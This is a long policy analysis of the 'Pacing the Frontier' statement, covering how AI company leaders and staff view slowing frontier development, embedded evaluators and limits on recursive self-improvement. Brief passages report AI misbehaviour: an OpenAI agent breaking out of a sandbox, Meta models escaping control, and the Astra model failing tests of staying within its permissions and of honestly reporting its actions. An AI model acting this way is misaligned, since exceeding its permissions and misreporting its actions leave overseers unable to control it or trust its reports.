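Sam Altman and Elon Musk both backed the call on the day it appeared, according to *Sam Altman, Elon Musk Back Anthropic CEO's Call to Slow AI Development* (Murphy, 2026). Musk's support is more surprising, because OpenAI had endorsed the July statement but nobody from Musk's xAI was on the launch list. Praising an essay commits a chief executive to much less than letting outsiders watch a training run. Amodei later noted that the Accord on Super Intelligence, a White House agreement with AI companies, had advocated steps similar to his first one.

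### Five principles for legislation

The second part of the essay appeared on 30 November, as a new Democratic majority in Congress was preparing to take up AI regulation. Amodei now proposed a federal law covering risk assessments, testing, embedded evaluators, a speed limit on self-improvement and the pace of the whole industry. The table compares this with his and Anthropic's June proposals. Some of the November details come from Stanton (2026), *Anthropic CEO names 5 principles for AI rules as Democrats eye oversight*.

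| Subject | June 2026 | November 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Risk assessment | Regular reports on a company's overall risks | An assessment whenever a company starts training a new frontier model or using it internally |
| Testing | Mandatory outside tests for four dangers | Mandatory tests by government agencies or licensed organisations |
| Power to block | Release of a model | Release, training and internal use |
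| Outside evaluators | Companies engage an independent evaluator | Evaluators work inside the company with roughly an employee's access |
| AI that improves AI | One of the four dangers to test for | A waiting period before a new model can help build its successors |
| Pace of the industry | No limit | A limit on how fast capabilities advance |
| State laws | Federal law replaces them on the safety matters it covers | Federal law is mostly a minimum, and states can go further |

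The power to block training and internal use matters most for recursive self-improvement, the concern behind the July statement. Recursive self-improvement happens inside a company, where a new model can start writing code and running experiments for the next one before any customer has used it, so a regulator who controls only releases would act too late.

The waiting period limits the same loop. Even if models became good enough at AI research to build their successors almost instantly, a legally required 60-day wait before each new model starts would limit the loop to six cycles a year, and a 90-day wait would limit it to four. BNN Bloomberg's *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI* (2026) reports that Amodei recommended a wait in that range.

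Amodei suggested blocking models across the industry if they reach certain levels of capability without matching improvements in safety and security, according to ABC News' *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* (2026). This is the closest he has come to describing how a government would pace frontier AI development. The block would depend on safety work, so a company that did the work quickly would lose little time.

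Anthropic changed its position on state laws. In June, its *Policy on the AI Exponential*, a legislative framework with the same title as the essay, called for "surgical" preemption, meaning the overriding of state laws by a federal one. States would have kept control of matters such as child safety, but not of the safety functions that the federal law covered. Amodei now wanted states to be free to go further in most areas. He also opposed letting companies escape liability for harm by showing that they had followed the rules.

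But Amodei had not simply become more willing to stop. In June, Anthropic was prepared to pause temporarily if its competitors did. In a November essay, he called stopping or pausing AI development "both infeasible and undesirable". The June offer was conditional, not a call for a pause. The two positions are compatible, since he may doubt that the competitors would ever agree.

### Whether Amodei should set the pace

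Dave Karpf, who has spent years critiquing manifestos by technology executives, replied to the September essay within a week in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* (Karpf, 2026). He believes Amodei means what he writes, but objects that Anthropic was winning the race and preparing to sell shares to the public. "He is not worried enough to delay going public," Karpf wrote. He expected Amodei to revise the proposals whenever they got in Anthropic's way.

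Karpf's best argument concerns the embedded evaluators. Amodei had compared them to the supervisors who work inside banks, but banks admit supervisors because the government makes them. Karpf also asked who would pay the evaluators. If Anthropic's backers paid them as well as Anthropic's own staff, they would not be independent. If they earned a fifth as much as the staff beside them for similar work, they would soon apply to join the company. He thought the result would probably resemble Arthur Andersen, the accounting firm that failed to expose fraud at its client Enron.

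He was less fair in claiming that Amodei wanted the industry to regulate itself. The September essay already asked governments to make other companies match Anthropic's first step. In November Amodei went further and wrote that "no one should trust self-regulation by large tech companies as a complete solution", because a single company that defected could put the public at risk. His proposal addresses the point about compulsion but not the question about pay.

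In a first test since then, Anthropic let METR's researchers review internal data and interview staff. ABC News reports that they found the models' ability to do well-specified tasks was improving about twice as fast as a year earlier, and that they attributed much of the speedup to help from AI. It is a good sign that outsiders could publish this. But the finding supports Amodei's argument that AI development is speeding up, so it doesn't show what would happen if evaluators found something Anthropic wanted to hide.

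METR's finding also puts Anthropic in an awkward position, since the company is speeding up while its chief executive calls for a slowdown. Anthropic argues that a pause by one company would mostly change who leads, because several companies and more than one country can build powerful AI. In September, Amodei wrote that not building powerful AI either deprives people of its benefits or leaves it to authoritarian powers. He also believes that Anthropic makes its competitors safer by staying near the front, in what he calls a "race to the top". For example, he asks recruits to tell the companies they turned down which of Anthropic's safety practices attracted them, and says those companies then take more interest in those practices.

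Amodei admits that a leading company speeds up the whole field, even though it also gains more influence over the others. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, argues that this is a bad trade because Anthropic's rivals copy its speed as well as its safety practices, and he considers even the best of those practices "woefully inadequate". He also points to a concession in one of Amodei's footnotes that the race to the top still works to some extent for a company that isn't in the lead. If so, Anthropic could slow down somewhat and keep part of its influence, which makes the argument for leading a good reason to stay in the race but a weaker reason to go at full speed.

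Anthropic has slowed down a little. It has begun working with embedded evaluators. It has also paused the general release of new advanced models so that safety measures can keep up, Eadicicco (2026) reported for CNN in *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*. It also postponed pretraining its next model from November to January, a delay of at least six weeks, to improve the model's alignment and the security of its weights, the trained parameters a thief would need to copy it. Amodei said that no incident had prompted the delay and that it would continue if the work wasn't finished.

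According to Lotz (2026), in *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay*, Amodei called six weeks "very substantial" because American frontier companies are rarely more than a few months apart. METR's finding supports him, since a company improving its models twice as fast loses about as much progress in six weeks as it would have lost in twelve a year earlier. Investors didn't seem to mind the delay, as Anthropic's shares rose 15.9 per cent on the day of the announcement. Share prices move for many reasons, though, especially at a company that had been listed only since 19 November.

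Anthropic's new waiting period is less impressive. After training a model that advances the frontier, the company will wait 14 days before using it for research on more capable successors. BNN Bloomberg notes that this is much shorter than the 60 to 90 days Amodei recommends. A 14-day wait would allow up to 26 rounds a year of models helping to develop their successors. Amodei has said that the period may get longer, and that even a short wait prevents a new model from starting work on the next one immediately.

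All these steps are voluntary, and in February Anthropic abandoned its earlier commitments to pause unilaterally. A law would be harder to abandon, but it may not come soon. Steven Cohen, a professor of public affairs at Columbia University, told Stanton that he expected the Trump administration to veto any AI regulation the Democrats passed.

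## OpenAI: signatures from its research leaders and the position of Sam Altman

OpenAI's two most senior researchers signed the statement on its first day, but its chief executive, Sam Altman, did not. Jakub Pachocki, the chief scientist, sets the direction of the company's research, and Mark Chen, the chief research officer, runs the organisation that carries it out. If the AI companies agreed to slow down, they would probably have to decide which of OpenAI's projects to delay.

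Wojciech Zaremba, a co-founder of OpenAI, now heads work on AI resilience at the OpenAI Foundation. Saachi Jain is head of safety. Dean Ball, the head of strategic futures, used to advise the White House on AI. Joshua Achiam gave no title in *Pacing the Frontier*, but thezvi identifies him as OpenAI's former head of mission alignment. Roon, a pseudonymous member of technical staff, may have more readers than any of the others.

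Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, is not among the executives at the top of the list either.

### Ball's and Achiam's reasons

Ball wanted a plan for how to slow down and left open whether anyone would ever need it. Neither Ball nor Achiam called for a slowdown, though some headlines said the signatories had.

Achiam had more doubts. He wrote in his comment on the website that he didn't know what form the tools should take, or whether automated AI research was the right thing for the government to pace. He hoped that the tools would not be "expansive or excessive". His doubt about pacing automated research comes close to disagreeing with the request, which is specifically about automated AI development.

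But Achiam ended by writing that many frontier capabilities are "dual use in a way that may justify pacing at this point". A dual-use technology can do harm or good, depending on who has it. So he seems to be concerned about what people could do with the models, as well as about models building their successors. His comment also left more room for pacing AI right away than the letter he signed.

### Altman's part in the statement

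On 29 July, Altman told reporters on Capitol Hill that OpenAI had helped to shape the statement's language, according to Axios. He also said that he had talked to White House officials about the "need to pace" AI as models became more capable, and that he thought this was in everyone's interest.

It isn't clear which words OpenAI suggested, or who suggested them. The company's involvement is slightly at odds with the description of the statement as an employee initiative. It also put OpenAI on the same side as Encode, one of the nonprofits supporting the initiative, which had campaigned against OpenAI's conversion to a for-profit structure. Any text that suited both organizations was probably going to be cautious.

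OpenAI then endorsed the statement in its own words, which thezvi reprinted. It expected that "at some point in the future" AI development might accelerate so much that the world would need to pace it. It hoped to help develop the tools for doing so under US government leadership, alongside other labs and "the open-source community". The statement itself doesn't mention open-source developers, but OpenAI had good reason to add them, because an agreement among a few companies would not bind people who build on published models. OpenAI made no promise in its endorsement about its own pace, whereas Anthropic had offered in June to slow down if its competitors verifiably did.

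An employee's signature, a company's endorsement and a chief executive's signature are different kinds of support. An employee's signature, even Pachocki's, did not commit OpenAI to anything. An endorsement is the company's official position, so legislators and journalists can hold the company to it, though the company chooses the wording. A chief executive who signs accepts the same text as everyone else and has the power to act on it. Anthropic gave all three kinds of support, and OpenAI gave all but the chief executive's signature.

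Altman's missing signature probably doesn't mean he opposed the statement. OpenAI helped write it and is unlikely to have endorsed it against his wishes. His reason for not signing is unclear. He doesn't seem to have signed later, either. Mowshowitz did not include him among OpenAI's key signatories when the letter had 1,224 signatures, and Axios described his part in the drafting without calling him a signatory.

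### Why Altman came to support pacing

In March 2023 the Future of Life Institute published an open letter asking AI companies for a six-month pause in training systems more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's best model. Altman agreed that the companies should take more care, but complained that the letter lacked most of the technical nuance about where a pause was needed. The July 2026 statement largely avoids this objection because it doesn't ask for a pause.

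Altman's view had also changed. According to Axios, he called the Hugging Face incident the first security breach he had felt "viscerally" and said it had forced OpenAI to pause training its own models. He later told the podcast *Invest Like the Best* that "we may have to pace the rate of AI development" so that society has time to "harden" around new capabilities, a word that in computer security means making a system more difficult to attack. His argument on the podcast was mostly that the rest of the world needed time to prepare, which is a milder claim than that the companies can't control what they are building.

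In an August interview with the podcaster David Senra, Altman warned that a handful of companies or people could end up controlling AI and leave everyone else without a say, as SiliconANGLE's *Sam Altman voices fears that control of AI could be centered* (2026) reported. A slowdown that the leading companies arranged among themselves might have this result, and it might also count as collusion under antitrust law. The companies could help write rules that keep smaller rivals out, a form of regulatory capture, in which regulation serves the companies it is meant to restrain.

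OpenAI's chief global affairs officer, Lehane, addressed part of this problem on 9 September in *The AI policy window is open. We need to act* (2026). He proposed that federal safety requirements cover only the few well-resourced labs at the frontier, and that public standards and independent checks replace the rules those labs now set for themselves. This would spare small companies the cost of the rules, but it would not stop the large ones from influencing what the rules say.

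### OpenAI's position in August and September

OpenAI's endorsement had described pacing as a future need, but within weeks the company was delaying its own work. On 18 August, OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* named two causes for concern: the Hugging Face incident, and early evidence that an upcoming model, Astra, might reach "Critical", the highest level of hacking ability in the company's safety framework. OpenAI paused its largest planned run of reinforcement learning while it strengthened its safeguards, according to eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold* (2026). Reinforcement learning is a stage of training in which a model attempts tasks and earns rewards for doing them well.

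By early September Pachocki had gone much further than the letter he signed. He wrote that no lab had solved alignment and monitoring well enough to keep scaling up responsibly "at maximum speed for much longer". He hoped voluntary slowdowns would become common until shared safety standards existed. *Pacing consensus* (Sloan, 2026) quoted the passage as a sign that even industry leaders now agreed on the need to slow down. Pachocki's argument is more worrying than Altman's on the podcast, because hardening society's defences would not help a company that could neither align nor monitor its own models.

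Lehane cited Pachocki's essay and turned some of it into company policy. OpenAI would press for international standards on when development should slow or stop, and would work on voluntary standards with other labs "with or without government support". This was a change from the July statement, which had asked the government to support the effort. Two days later, *OpenAI seizes on rogue AI fears, pinkie promises it's being responsible* (Siddiqui, 2026) cited a Bloomberg report that Altman had talked to staff about coordinating a voluntary pause with rival labs.

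All this happened before Amodei published his September essay, so Altman's support for it was not a sudden change of view. Manton Reece's blog post *Pacing the Frontier* reproduces a reply in which Altman also promised to match Anthropic by giving independent evaluators "employee-like access".

OpenAI still wanted to automate AI research. Lehane wrote that fully autonomous recursive self-improvement was not happening and that OpenAI should not pursue it until it was safe, but he also said the company aimed to build automated AI researchers that work "under human supervision". That supervision is the difference between OpenAI's goal and the loop that the signatories fear, and it will become harder to provide as the systems do more of the work and do it faster.

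### The shelving of GPT-6.1 Astra

On 28 September the Wall Street Journal reported that OpenAI had scrapped the planned October release of its GPT-6.1 Astra model. OpenAI confirmed the decision and said the model "didn't quite meet the bar" for safety (Ray 2026, *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn’t Quite Meet the Bar'*).

Jain's reasons were that the model had done worse than its predecessor on two evaluations, according to Kanchwala (2026) in *'More Deceptive Than Predecessor'*. One tested whether it stayed within its permissions, and the other tested how it reported its own actions. Either fault would be a problem in a model that works unsupervised for hours. Together they are worse, because a model that exceeds its permissions and then misreports what it did is much harder to catch.

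This is the clearest documented case of an OpenAI signatory publicly defending a delay to the company's own product. But the decision covered only one release and required nothing of other companies. Withholding a model from customers also does not necessarily keep a company from using it in its own research, although OpenAI had introduced an alignment test that Astra models had to pass before wider use inside the company.

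Jackson (2026), in *Scrapping Astra 6.1 looks like a good call*, gave OpenAI credit for the decision but argued that a private company should not be making it. Jackson has a point, because the same company could also decide on its own to release its next model, perhaps when a rival has just launched something better.

OpenAI itself proposed a more formal procedure on the day of the Journal's report. Its paper *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* argues that developers should have to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier reinforcement learning run. Ideally this documentation would be a safety case, an evidence-based argument about a system's risks of the kind the nuclear and aviation industries use. OpenAI calls this an aspiration and acknowledges that AI is hard to assess so rigorously because each new level of capability brings unexpected behaviour.

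Earlier in September OpenAI had also suspended work on its strongest models because an agent had broken out of a sandbox, an isolated environment for running models safely. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get*, quotes OpenAI as saying that the suspension came "at a real competitive cost". That is plausible, but it is hard to judge from outside how much the suspension hurt OpenAI. According to Siddiqui, heavy use of Astra had left the company so short of computing power that it stopped accepting new subscribers to its $200 ChatGPT Pro plan. A pause in training may therefore have freed some chips for paying customers.

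### From containment to limits on superintelligence

In October, OpenAI's *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II* made pacing the frontier one of the company's three policy aims and promised concrete proposals "soon". Altman explained to employees three proposals that the industry had discussed. The Information's *OpenAI's 'Pacing 2.0' Problem* predicted that OpenAI would soon learn how hard pacing is, and how much harder it is to get every frontier developer to agree on how to do it.

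OpenAI's next major safety document was about containing models. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, published on 18 November, sets out safeguards for three stages of a model's life:

- During research, OpenAI keeps models in sandboxes.
- Before and during internal use, it tests their alignment and monitors their behaviour closely.
- After release, it guards against misuse and misalignment on a large scale.

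According to a Japanese news report, 日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (2026), OpenAI trains models without an internet connection, and work stops automatically if monitoring shows that a model has reached the internet anyway. For research workloads, OpenAI can cut off a model's output within 35 seconds of an order to stop.

These measures are a direct response to the Hugging Face incident. They do not set a pace for the industry, or even for OpenAI, though the company says its stricter requirements are slowing its releases.

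OpenAI published its promised proposal on pacing, *People must remain in control of the future*, on 30 November, the same day as Amodei's second essay. In it, Altman and Brockman called for limits on how capable superintelligence, meaning AI far more intelligent than people, becomes "relative to people". The limits could rise as safety methods improved and human abilities grew, but a company would have to show that it had adequate safeguards before passing each one. They wrote that they would rather never build superintelligence than give up human control of the future, and that every frontier lab should be willing to make the same commitment. They still thought it "imperative to continue building smarter AI".

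Any such limit needs a way to measure capability. Pachocki had suggested one the week before, perplexity, and published OpenAI's own scores, as Constantin reports. Perplexity measures how well a model predicts text. If the model gives probabilities p₁, p₂, … pₙ to the n words that actually come next, its perplexity is

exp(−(ln p₁ + ln p₂ + … + ln pₙ) / n).

A model that gives every correct word a probability of one in eight has a perplexity of 8, as if it were choosing among eight equally likely words. Lower scores are better. In practice, models predict fragments of words, but perplexity works the same way.

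A single number such as perplexity would make it easier for rivals to agree on a limit, provided they all tested their models on the same text and nobody had trained on it. But perplexity would miss some of the most important progress, because reinforcement learning can make a model much better at hacking or research without making it better at predicting ordinary text. A company could therefore stay within the limit and still build something far more dangerous. OpenAI partly allows for this by proposing that the first threshold depend on whether people can still monitor what models do.

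Landymore (2026) mocked Altman in *Sam Altman Says He's Deeply Concerned AI Is Progressing Too Fast* for worrying about a technology he could do something about himself. OpenAI replies that without shared rules, careful labs would fall behind careless ones. But Altman and Brockman did not specify where the first limit should be, who would check that companies kept to it, or what would happen to a company that broke it.

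## Google, Meta and the smaller companies

Google and Meta had not endorsed the statement when thezvi covered it on 29 July, and they do not appear to have done so since. The best guide to each company's own view is what its leaders said elsewhere that month. Meta's leaders sounded very different from the statement the company's chief scientist had signed.

### Zhao, Song and Zuckerberg at Meta

Three senior people at Meta signed on the first day: Shengjia Zhao, the chief scientist; Dawn Song, a vice-president for AI research; and Summer Yue, the director of alignment and risk. Zhao and Song explained on the website why they had signed, but Yue left no comment.

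In a short comment in *Pacing the Frontier*, Zhao writes that the leading labs are very close to AI that outdoes the best people on almost every measure of intelligence, and he expects "unprecedented social and safety risks". He is much vaguer about the remedy, asking developers to show "responsibility and thoughtfulness" without mentioning pacing, governments or other companies.

Song wrote at much greater length and more cautiously. She began with her own work on CyberGym and ExploitGym, which test whether AI agents can find and exploit real software flaws. She wrote that the results show agents can now do this, and that without safeguards it could make large-scale cyberattacks possible. She added that many researchers think recursive self-improvement is plausible within a few years.

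Even so, Song called pacing "a heavy-handed and potentially extreme measure" that the world may never need. She signed because a pacing mechanism takes time to design properly. A bad one could do more harm than good, and a government that starts during a crisis will probably produce a bad one. She wanted any system to be international, since no single lab or country can pace frontier development while everyone else is racing. She also wanted regulators to base it on risks they can measure and verify, not on arbitrary thresholds.

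She distinguished building the tools from "deciding when, or whether, to use" them, which she thought should require "broad international consensus". That standard would be hard to meet, because a country that was winning the race could block their use indefinitely by withholding its agreement.

Notebookcheck credited Song's remark about CyberGym and ExploitGym to Ilya Sutskever, possibly because the website puts each commenter's name below the comment. A reader who expects the name to come first would credit the comment to the person named above it. On 29 July, the name directly above Song's comment in *Pacing the Frontier* was Zhao's, so the same mistake would have credited the remark to Zhao. In the launch-day copy, names come first, and the remark is clearly Song's.

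On the day the statement came out, Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, attacked rival labs in the New York Times. He said their discourse was "overwhelmingly filled with doom" and that tightly controlling AI would mean "abandoning our values", as The Next Web reported. He also argued that day for "personal superintelligence", very powerful AI that would be available to almost everyone. According to Axios, he presented this as a safeguard against a handful of companies and governments controlling the technology.

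Zuckerberg and his chief scientist, Zhao, disagree about how worried people should be. Zuckerberg could have cited Zhao's comment as an example of the doom talk he was complaining about if an Anthropic executive had written it.

They may disagree less about what to do. Zuckerberg was objecting to a few people deciding who gets to use powerful AI, whereas the statement is about how fast companies develop it. Neither Zhao nor Song proposed restricting access to models, and Song shared some of Zuckerberg's wariness and warned against rules that stifle innovation. But slowing down every company would require giving somebody power over what Meta trains. Most people would consider that tight control, and Zuckerberg probably wouldn't welcome it.

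Meta had already said in 2025 that it would "stop development" if one of its models reached a critical level of risk that it could not reduce. Senator Bernie Sanders quoted this pledge in an August letter to Zuckerberg, Altman and Amodei, which thezvi reprinted in *The Pacing of the Frontier*. The pledge goes further than anything Zhao signed, because it commits Meta to stop whether or not its competitors do.

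Citing the signatures, Sanders also told the three chief executives that their own top scientists agreed with him. He called the tools in the statement "a pause button" and demanded that the companies press it immediately. He added that Meta, after an internal review, had reported its own models escaping its control. Song had carefully distinguished building the tools from using them, but within weeks Sanders was citing the statement in support of using them.

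### The open-weights letter of 24 July

Four days before the statement, a group of companies published another open letter, *Open Weights and American AI Leadership*. If a company publishes a model's weights, anyone with suitable computers can download, change and run it. According to Willison, Microsoft organised the letter and 235 companies signed it, including Nvidia, Amazon and the Linux Foundation. Axios gives more of the credit to Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, and also names Meta and Google as signers. OpenAI signed later, and Anthropic did not sign.

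The companies were trying to persuade the US government not to restrict open models on safety grounds. They argued that closed models are not automatically safe, since thieves can steal them, customers can misuse them, and they can fail in ways that outsiders never see. They said that if everyone depends on a few closed models, each one is a single point of failure, whereas many more researchers can look for faults in open models and fix them. The companies also defended distillation, which means training one model on the outputs of another.

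Anthropic published its own position three days later. It said it had never advocated a ban on open-weights models, but it wanted a crackdown on industrial-scale distillation. Amodei was afraid that authoritarian governments would build stronger models than America's, and that people would use AI for cyberattacks or biological weapons.

Companies signed the first letter, but individual employees signed the second. The Next Web was therefore only partly right when it called the letters "whiplash" and wrote that the same companies had spent the previous week arguing the opposite case.

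| Company | Signed the open-weights letter | Endorsed the July statement as a company | Had employees on the launch list |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Yes, after publication | Yes | Yes |
| Anthropic | No | Yes | Yes |
| Google | Yes | No | Yes |
| Meta | Yes | No | Yes |
| Microsoft | Yes | No | One |
| Amazon | Yes | No | One |
| Nvidia | Yes | No | None |

OpenAI is the only company in the table that backed both open weights and a way to pace development. Google and Meta supported open weights, while some of their staff asked for a way to pace development. That may indicate internal disagreement, but neither company contradicted itself.

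OpenAI's position on openness and pacing is also consistent, at least in principle, because who can use an existing model is a separate question from how quickly developers build a more capable one. A government could limit how fast companies train new frontier models and still let them publish the weights of the models they have.

The two aims are harder to combine in practice. Developers cannot recall a model's weights after publishing them. If an open model became good enough to do AI research by itself, anyone with enough computing power could use it to build a better one, whatever the large companies had agreed. Distillation also helps other developers catch up with a leader that has slowed down, which uses up the time the slowdown was meant to provide.

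A person can therefore sensibly support both letters if open models stay well behind the frontier, or if the pacing tools control large amounts of computing power regardless of who owns it. The first condition already looked doubtful in July because, according to Axios, the Chinese open-weight model Kimi K3 had just reached frontier-level performance.

### Google DeepMind's leaders

Google's most senior signatories on the first day were Anca Dragan, its vice-president for AI safety and alignment, and Jasjeet Sekhon, the chief strategy officer of Google DeepMind. Shane Legg signed after the launch. On 19 September, *Pacing the Frontier* had 1,386 signatories and listed him fifth.

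In a comment added after the launch, Sekhon said he expects an "intelligence explosion" with enormous benefits, from curing diseases to understanding the cosmos. He thinks people can manage the risks only if they build the tools for pacing before they need them. But he wrote of pacing "the frontier of the riskiest capabilities", which is narrower than the request he signed. Under his version, a regulator might restrict an AI system's hacking skills and leave its medical knowledge alone. This would preserve more of AI's benefits than slowing everything down, if developers could separate dangerous skills from useful ones. That may be difficult, because a model that gets better at programming usually gets better at finding flaws in programs too.

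Legg is DeepMind's chief AGI (artificial general intelligence) scientist. DeepMind defines AGI as an AI system with all the cognitive abilities of the human brain. In September he told the Financial Times that AI was advancing very fast and that its capabilities must not get ahead of safety, according to the Chinese news site 凤凰网's *DeepMind联合创始人警告：AI能力不能跑在安全前面* (2026). He thought Amodei's idea of slowing releases without halting research was worth considering, but said people still had to work out how to do it.

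In the same interview Legg rejected claims by Huang and by OpenAI's Greg Brockman that AGI had already arrived with GPT-6 Astra. He doubted that Astra met even OpenAI's own definition, which requires a system to do most economically valuable cognitive work, but he put the chance of a "minimal" AGI by 2028 at 50 per cent. Legg signed the statement but was less impressed by current models than Huang, who had campaigned for open weights.

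Dragan left no comment on the launch list, but she published an essay in September with Rohin Shah, another Google signatory. It appeared on the website of the DeepMind Institute, a new body led by Legg, Demis Hassabis and the Google executive James Manyika. Dragan and Shah wanted companies to keep the "chain of thought" readable. This is the reasoning that some models write out before they answer, and people can check it for signs of deception.

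According to 凤凰网, they described a worrying decline in the transparency of Astra's reasoning and argued that competition gives companies less incentive to fix such problems. They thought regulation could help, and that the industry could keep building more capable models if developers designed them to be transparent. That condition doesn't limit how fast companies make progress, so their position is more moderate than some readers might expect from a signatory who runs a safety team. It was also convenient for Google, since the model they criticised belonged to OpenAI.

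Hassabis, the chief executive of Google DeepMind, was not on the launch list. On 14 July, two weeks before the statement, he had proposed an AI standards body (Deutscher, 2026, *Google DeepMind CEO Demis Hassabis calls for creation of AI standards body*, SiliconANGLE). AI companies would pay for it, and the federal government would oversee it. It would test the most capable models for threats to national security before release, according to the Taiwanese site TechNews' *監管前沿 AI 刻不容緩，Demis Hassabis 籲美國設立獨立標準機構* (2026). Companies would take part voluntarily at first, though the reviews could later become binding. Hassabis also thought international regulators needed to act immediately.

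A standards body of this kind could delay a dangerous model, but it couldn't control the speed of the industry as a whole. Hassabis seems to have wanted the option of slowing the industry as well. Stephanie Chan, a research scientist at Google, wrote in her comment on the statement that he was among the leaders who had "publicly supported the ability to slow down". That is roughly what the signatories asked for, so it is odd that he didn't sign.

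Hassabis has no general objection to joint statements. In 2023 he signed the Center for AI Safety's *Statement on AI Risk*, which called for treating the risk of extinction from AI as a global priority. Legg, Song, Sutskever, Altman and Amodei signed it too. Neither Hassabis nor Google seems to have said why he didn't sign the Pacing the Frontier letter. He may have preferred to promote his own plan, or worried that people would take his signature as Google's official position.

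Hassabis is very unlikely to have signed later. He was not among the twenty people at the top of the list on 19 September. The organisers had added Legg and Sutskever to that group after they signed, and would hardly have left Hassabis among the engineers further down.

### Thinking Machines, Safe Superintelligence and Inherent

The first name on the list is John Schulman, a co-founder of OpenAI who is now chief scientist of Thinking Machines, a much smaller company. Five of his colleagues also signed on the first day.

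Schulman said he signed because he thought the statement would help establish "common knowledge" that AI companies might need ways to coordinate. Something is common knowledge if everyone knows it, everyone knows that the others know it, and so on. He also hoped the companies would voluntarily start designing these coordination mechanisms without waiting for the government. That goes beyond the statement, which doesn't ask the companies to do anything in the meantime.

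Ilya Sutskever, who runs Safe Superintelligence, signed after the launch and was sixth on the website in September, just below Legg. He wrote that dealing with the power of future AI "will require unprecedented measures, such as the ones described here". Like Song, he thought that pacing would work only if it was international and that doing it badly could make things worse. But he seems to expect that the world will need pacing, which Song called potentially extreme and said might never be needed.

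His signature also gave the list a second chief executive of a well-known AI company, after Amodei. Anthropic's Jack Clark wrote in his newsletter, *Import AI 467*, that the list had senior people from "all the major Western AI labs", and he named Safe Superintelligence as one of them.

Inherent's chief executive, Tantum Collins, and chief scientist, Edward Hughes, both signed, along with one member of technical staff. Inherent did not endorse the statement as a company, but its leaders' signatures brought it closer to doing so than Google or Meta. Hughes was more concerned with understanding AI's effects on society than with losing control of it. He argued that the benefits depend on how people use many AI systems together, which researchers need time to study. He hoped that pacing would lead to AI that is cooperative as well as self-improving.

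Microsoft, Amazon, EleutherAI and Mistral each had one signatory. Ben Bariach signed from Microsoft and Adam Venis from Amazon, both without a job title. Gonçalo Paulo studies the inner workings of models at EleutherAI, a nonprofit research group known for publishing its models openly. Mistral, a French company whose signatory was anonymous, has also published the weights of many of its models. At least two people from organisations with a stake in open models were therefore willing to ask for a way to pace AI, though two are too few to indicate what their colleagues think.

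### Companies with nobody on the list

xAI, now part of SpaceX, was the most obvious absence from the launch list. Mowshowitz noticed this, and later evidence supports him over Le360, which named xAI as an employer of signatories. Nobody from xAI was among the twenty people at the top of the website in September. Clark did not mention the company either when he listed the labs with senior signatories, when the letter had around 1,337 signatories in total. His claim about all the major Western labs is true only if xAI doesn't count as one.

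A more junior employee of xAI could still have signed, in which case Le360 was right. It is less clear why no senior person did. Igor Babuschkin, an xAI co-founder, signed the 2023 statement on extinction, and Musk backed Amodei's call for a slowdown in September, so hostility to the idea is a poor explanation. The organisers may have had few contacts there. Mowshowitz also referred to "what is left of" xAI, which suggests there may not have been many people to ask.

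No Chinese company appears on the launch list. This is unsurprising, since the statement is a request to the US government, and an employee in China might have taken a considerable risk by signing it. But Kimi K3 had shown that Chinese developers could reach the frontier, and Song and Sutskever both thought pacing would fail unless it was international. The list doesn't show whether anyone at the Chinese companies agrees.

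## What engineers and researchers without executive titles said

Seventy of the 1,134 people on the launch list left a comment on the *Pacing the Frontier* website. Four of the commenters were chief scientists or vice-presidents, including Shengjia Zhao, Dawn Song and John Schulman. The other 66 were mostly engineers and researchers, and their comments are the best evidence of what people without executive titles thought they were signing.

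Only about 6 per cent of signatories commented. Commenting was optional, so people with strong views are probably overrepresented. Few anonymous signatories commented (5 of 267, compared with 65 of the 867 who gave a name). The counts below therefore describe only the comments and can't be generalised to all signatories.

The table sorts the 66 comments by what each person asked for. This takes some judgement. Max Kaufmann of Anthropic, for example, wrote that things were going too fast but didn't name a remedy.

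| What the commenter wanted | Comments | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| A slower pace now or soon | 9 | Leo Gao, David Clyde, Max Kaufmann |
| The option to slow down, or preparation for it | 19 | Micah Carroll, Jeremy Hadfield, Danny Sawyer |
| Coordination, oversight or regulation, with no request for a slowdown | 23 | Francesca Surraco, Michael Thiessen, Lauren Deason |
| Something else, usually a warning without a specific remedy | 15 | Elizabeth Edwards-Appell, Patryk Grzelak |

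Most of these comments fit Peter Wildeford's impression that the signatories didn't want a pause. Only nine people asked for more than the statement does, and that count is generous, since it includes a principal engineer at Google who wrote that "we should not rush into it". More surprisingly, fewer than half of the commenters asked for a slowdown or the means to bring one about, although that was the subject of the statement.

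### Slowing down now, or having the option

Gao, the OpenAI researcher who wrote that survival depends on slowing the race, compared an intelligence explosion to a runaway nuclear chain reaction. Clyde, who works on pretraining at OpenAI, feared every path without a negotiated slowdown in the near future. Clyde doubted the world could negotiate one fast enough, and signed partly because a show of broad agreement might help.

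Luke Bennett, a manager on Anthropic's technical staff, wrote that there was "nothing to lose from collectively slowing down". This is too strong, because a slowdown would also delay cures that AI might help to find. Anthropic's chief executive wants AI soon because people are dying of diseases that it might help to cure.

Of the nine people who wanted a slower pace, three worked at Anthropic, three at Google, two at OpenAI and one at Meta, the four companies with the most signatories. Walker Smith, the data engineer from Meta, was the only commenter to mention the Hugging Face incident, calling it a clear warning sign. It is odd that nobody else did, since OpenAI had admitted responsibility a week earlier, but some may have written their comments before they knew, while the petition was still private.

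Carroll, who works on preparing for misalignment at OpenAI, wrote that in the near future the world may urgently want an internationally coordinated slowdown "or an indefinite ban on AI development". No other commenter mentioned a ban. In July, Carroll asked only for the trust and infrastructure that would make one possible at short notice.

Hadfield, a member of technical staff at Anthropic, didn't think the current pace was dangerous but thought that faster AI research could make it so within a couple of years. Hadfield called having the option to slow down "a no-brainer". Nate Kratzer, a data scientist at Meta, expected AI to turn out well but thought the chance of a catastrophe was high enough to justify preparing for one.

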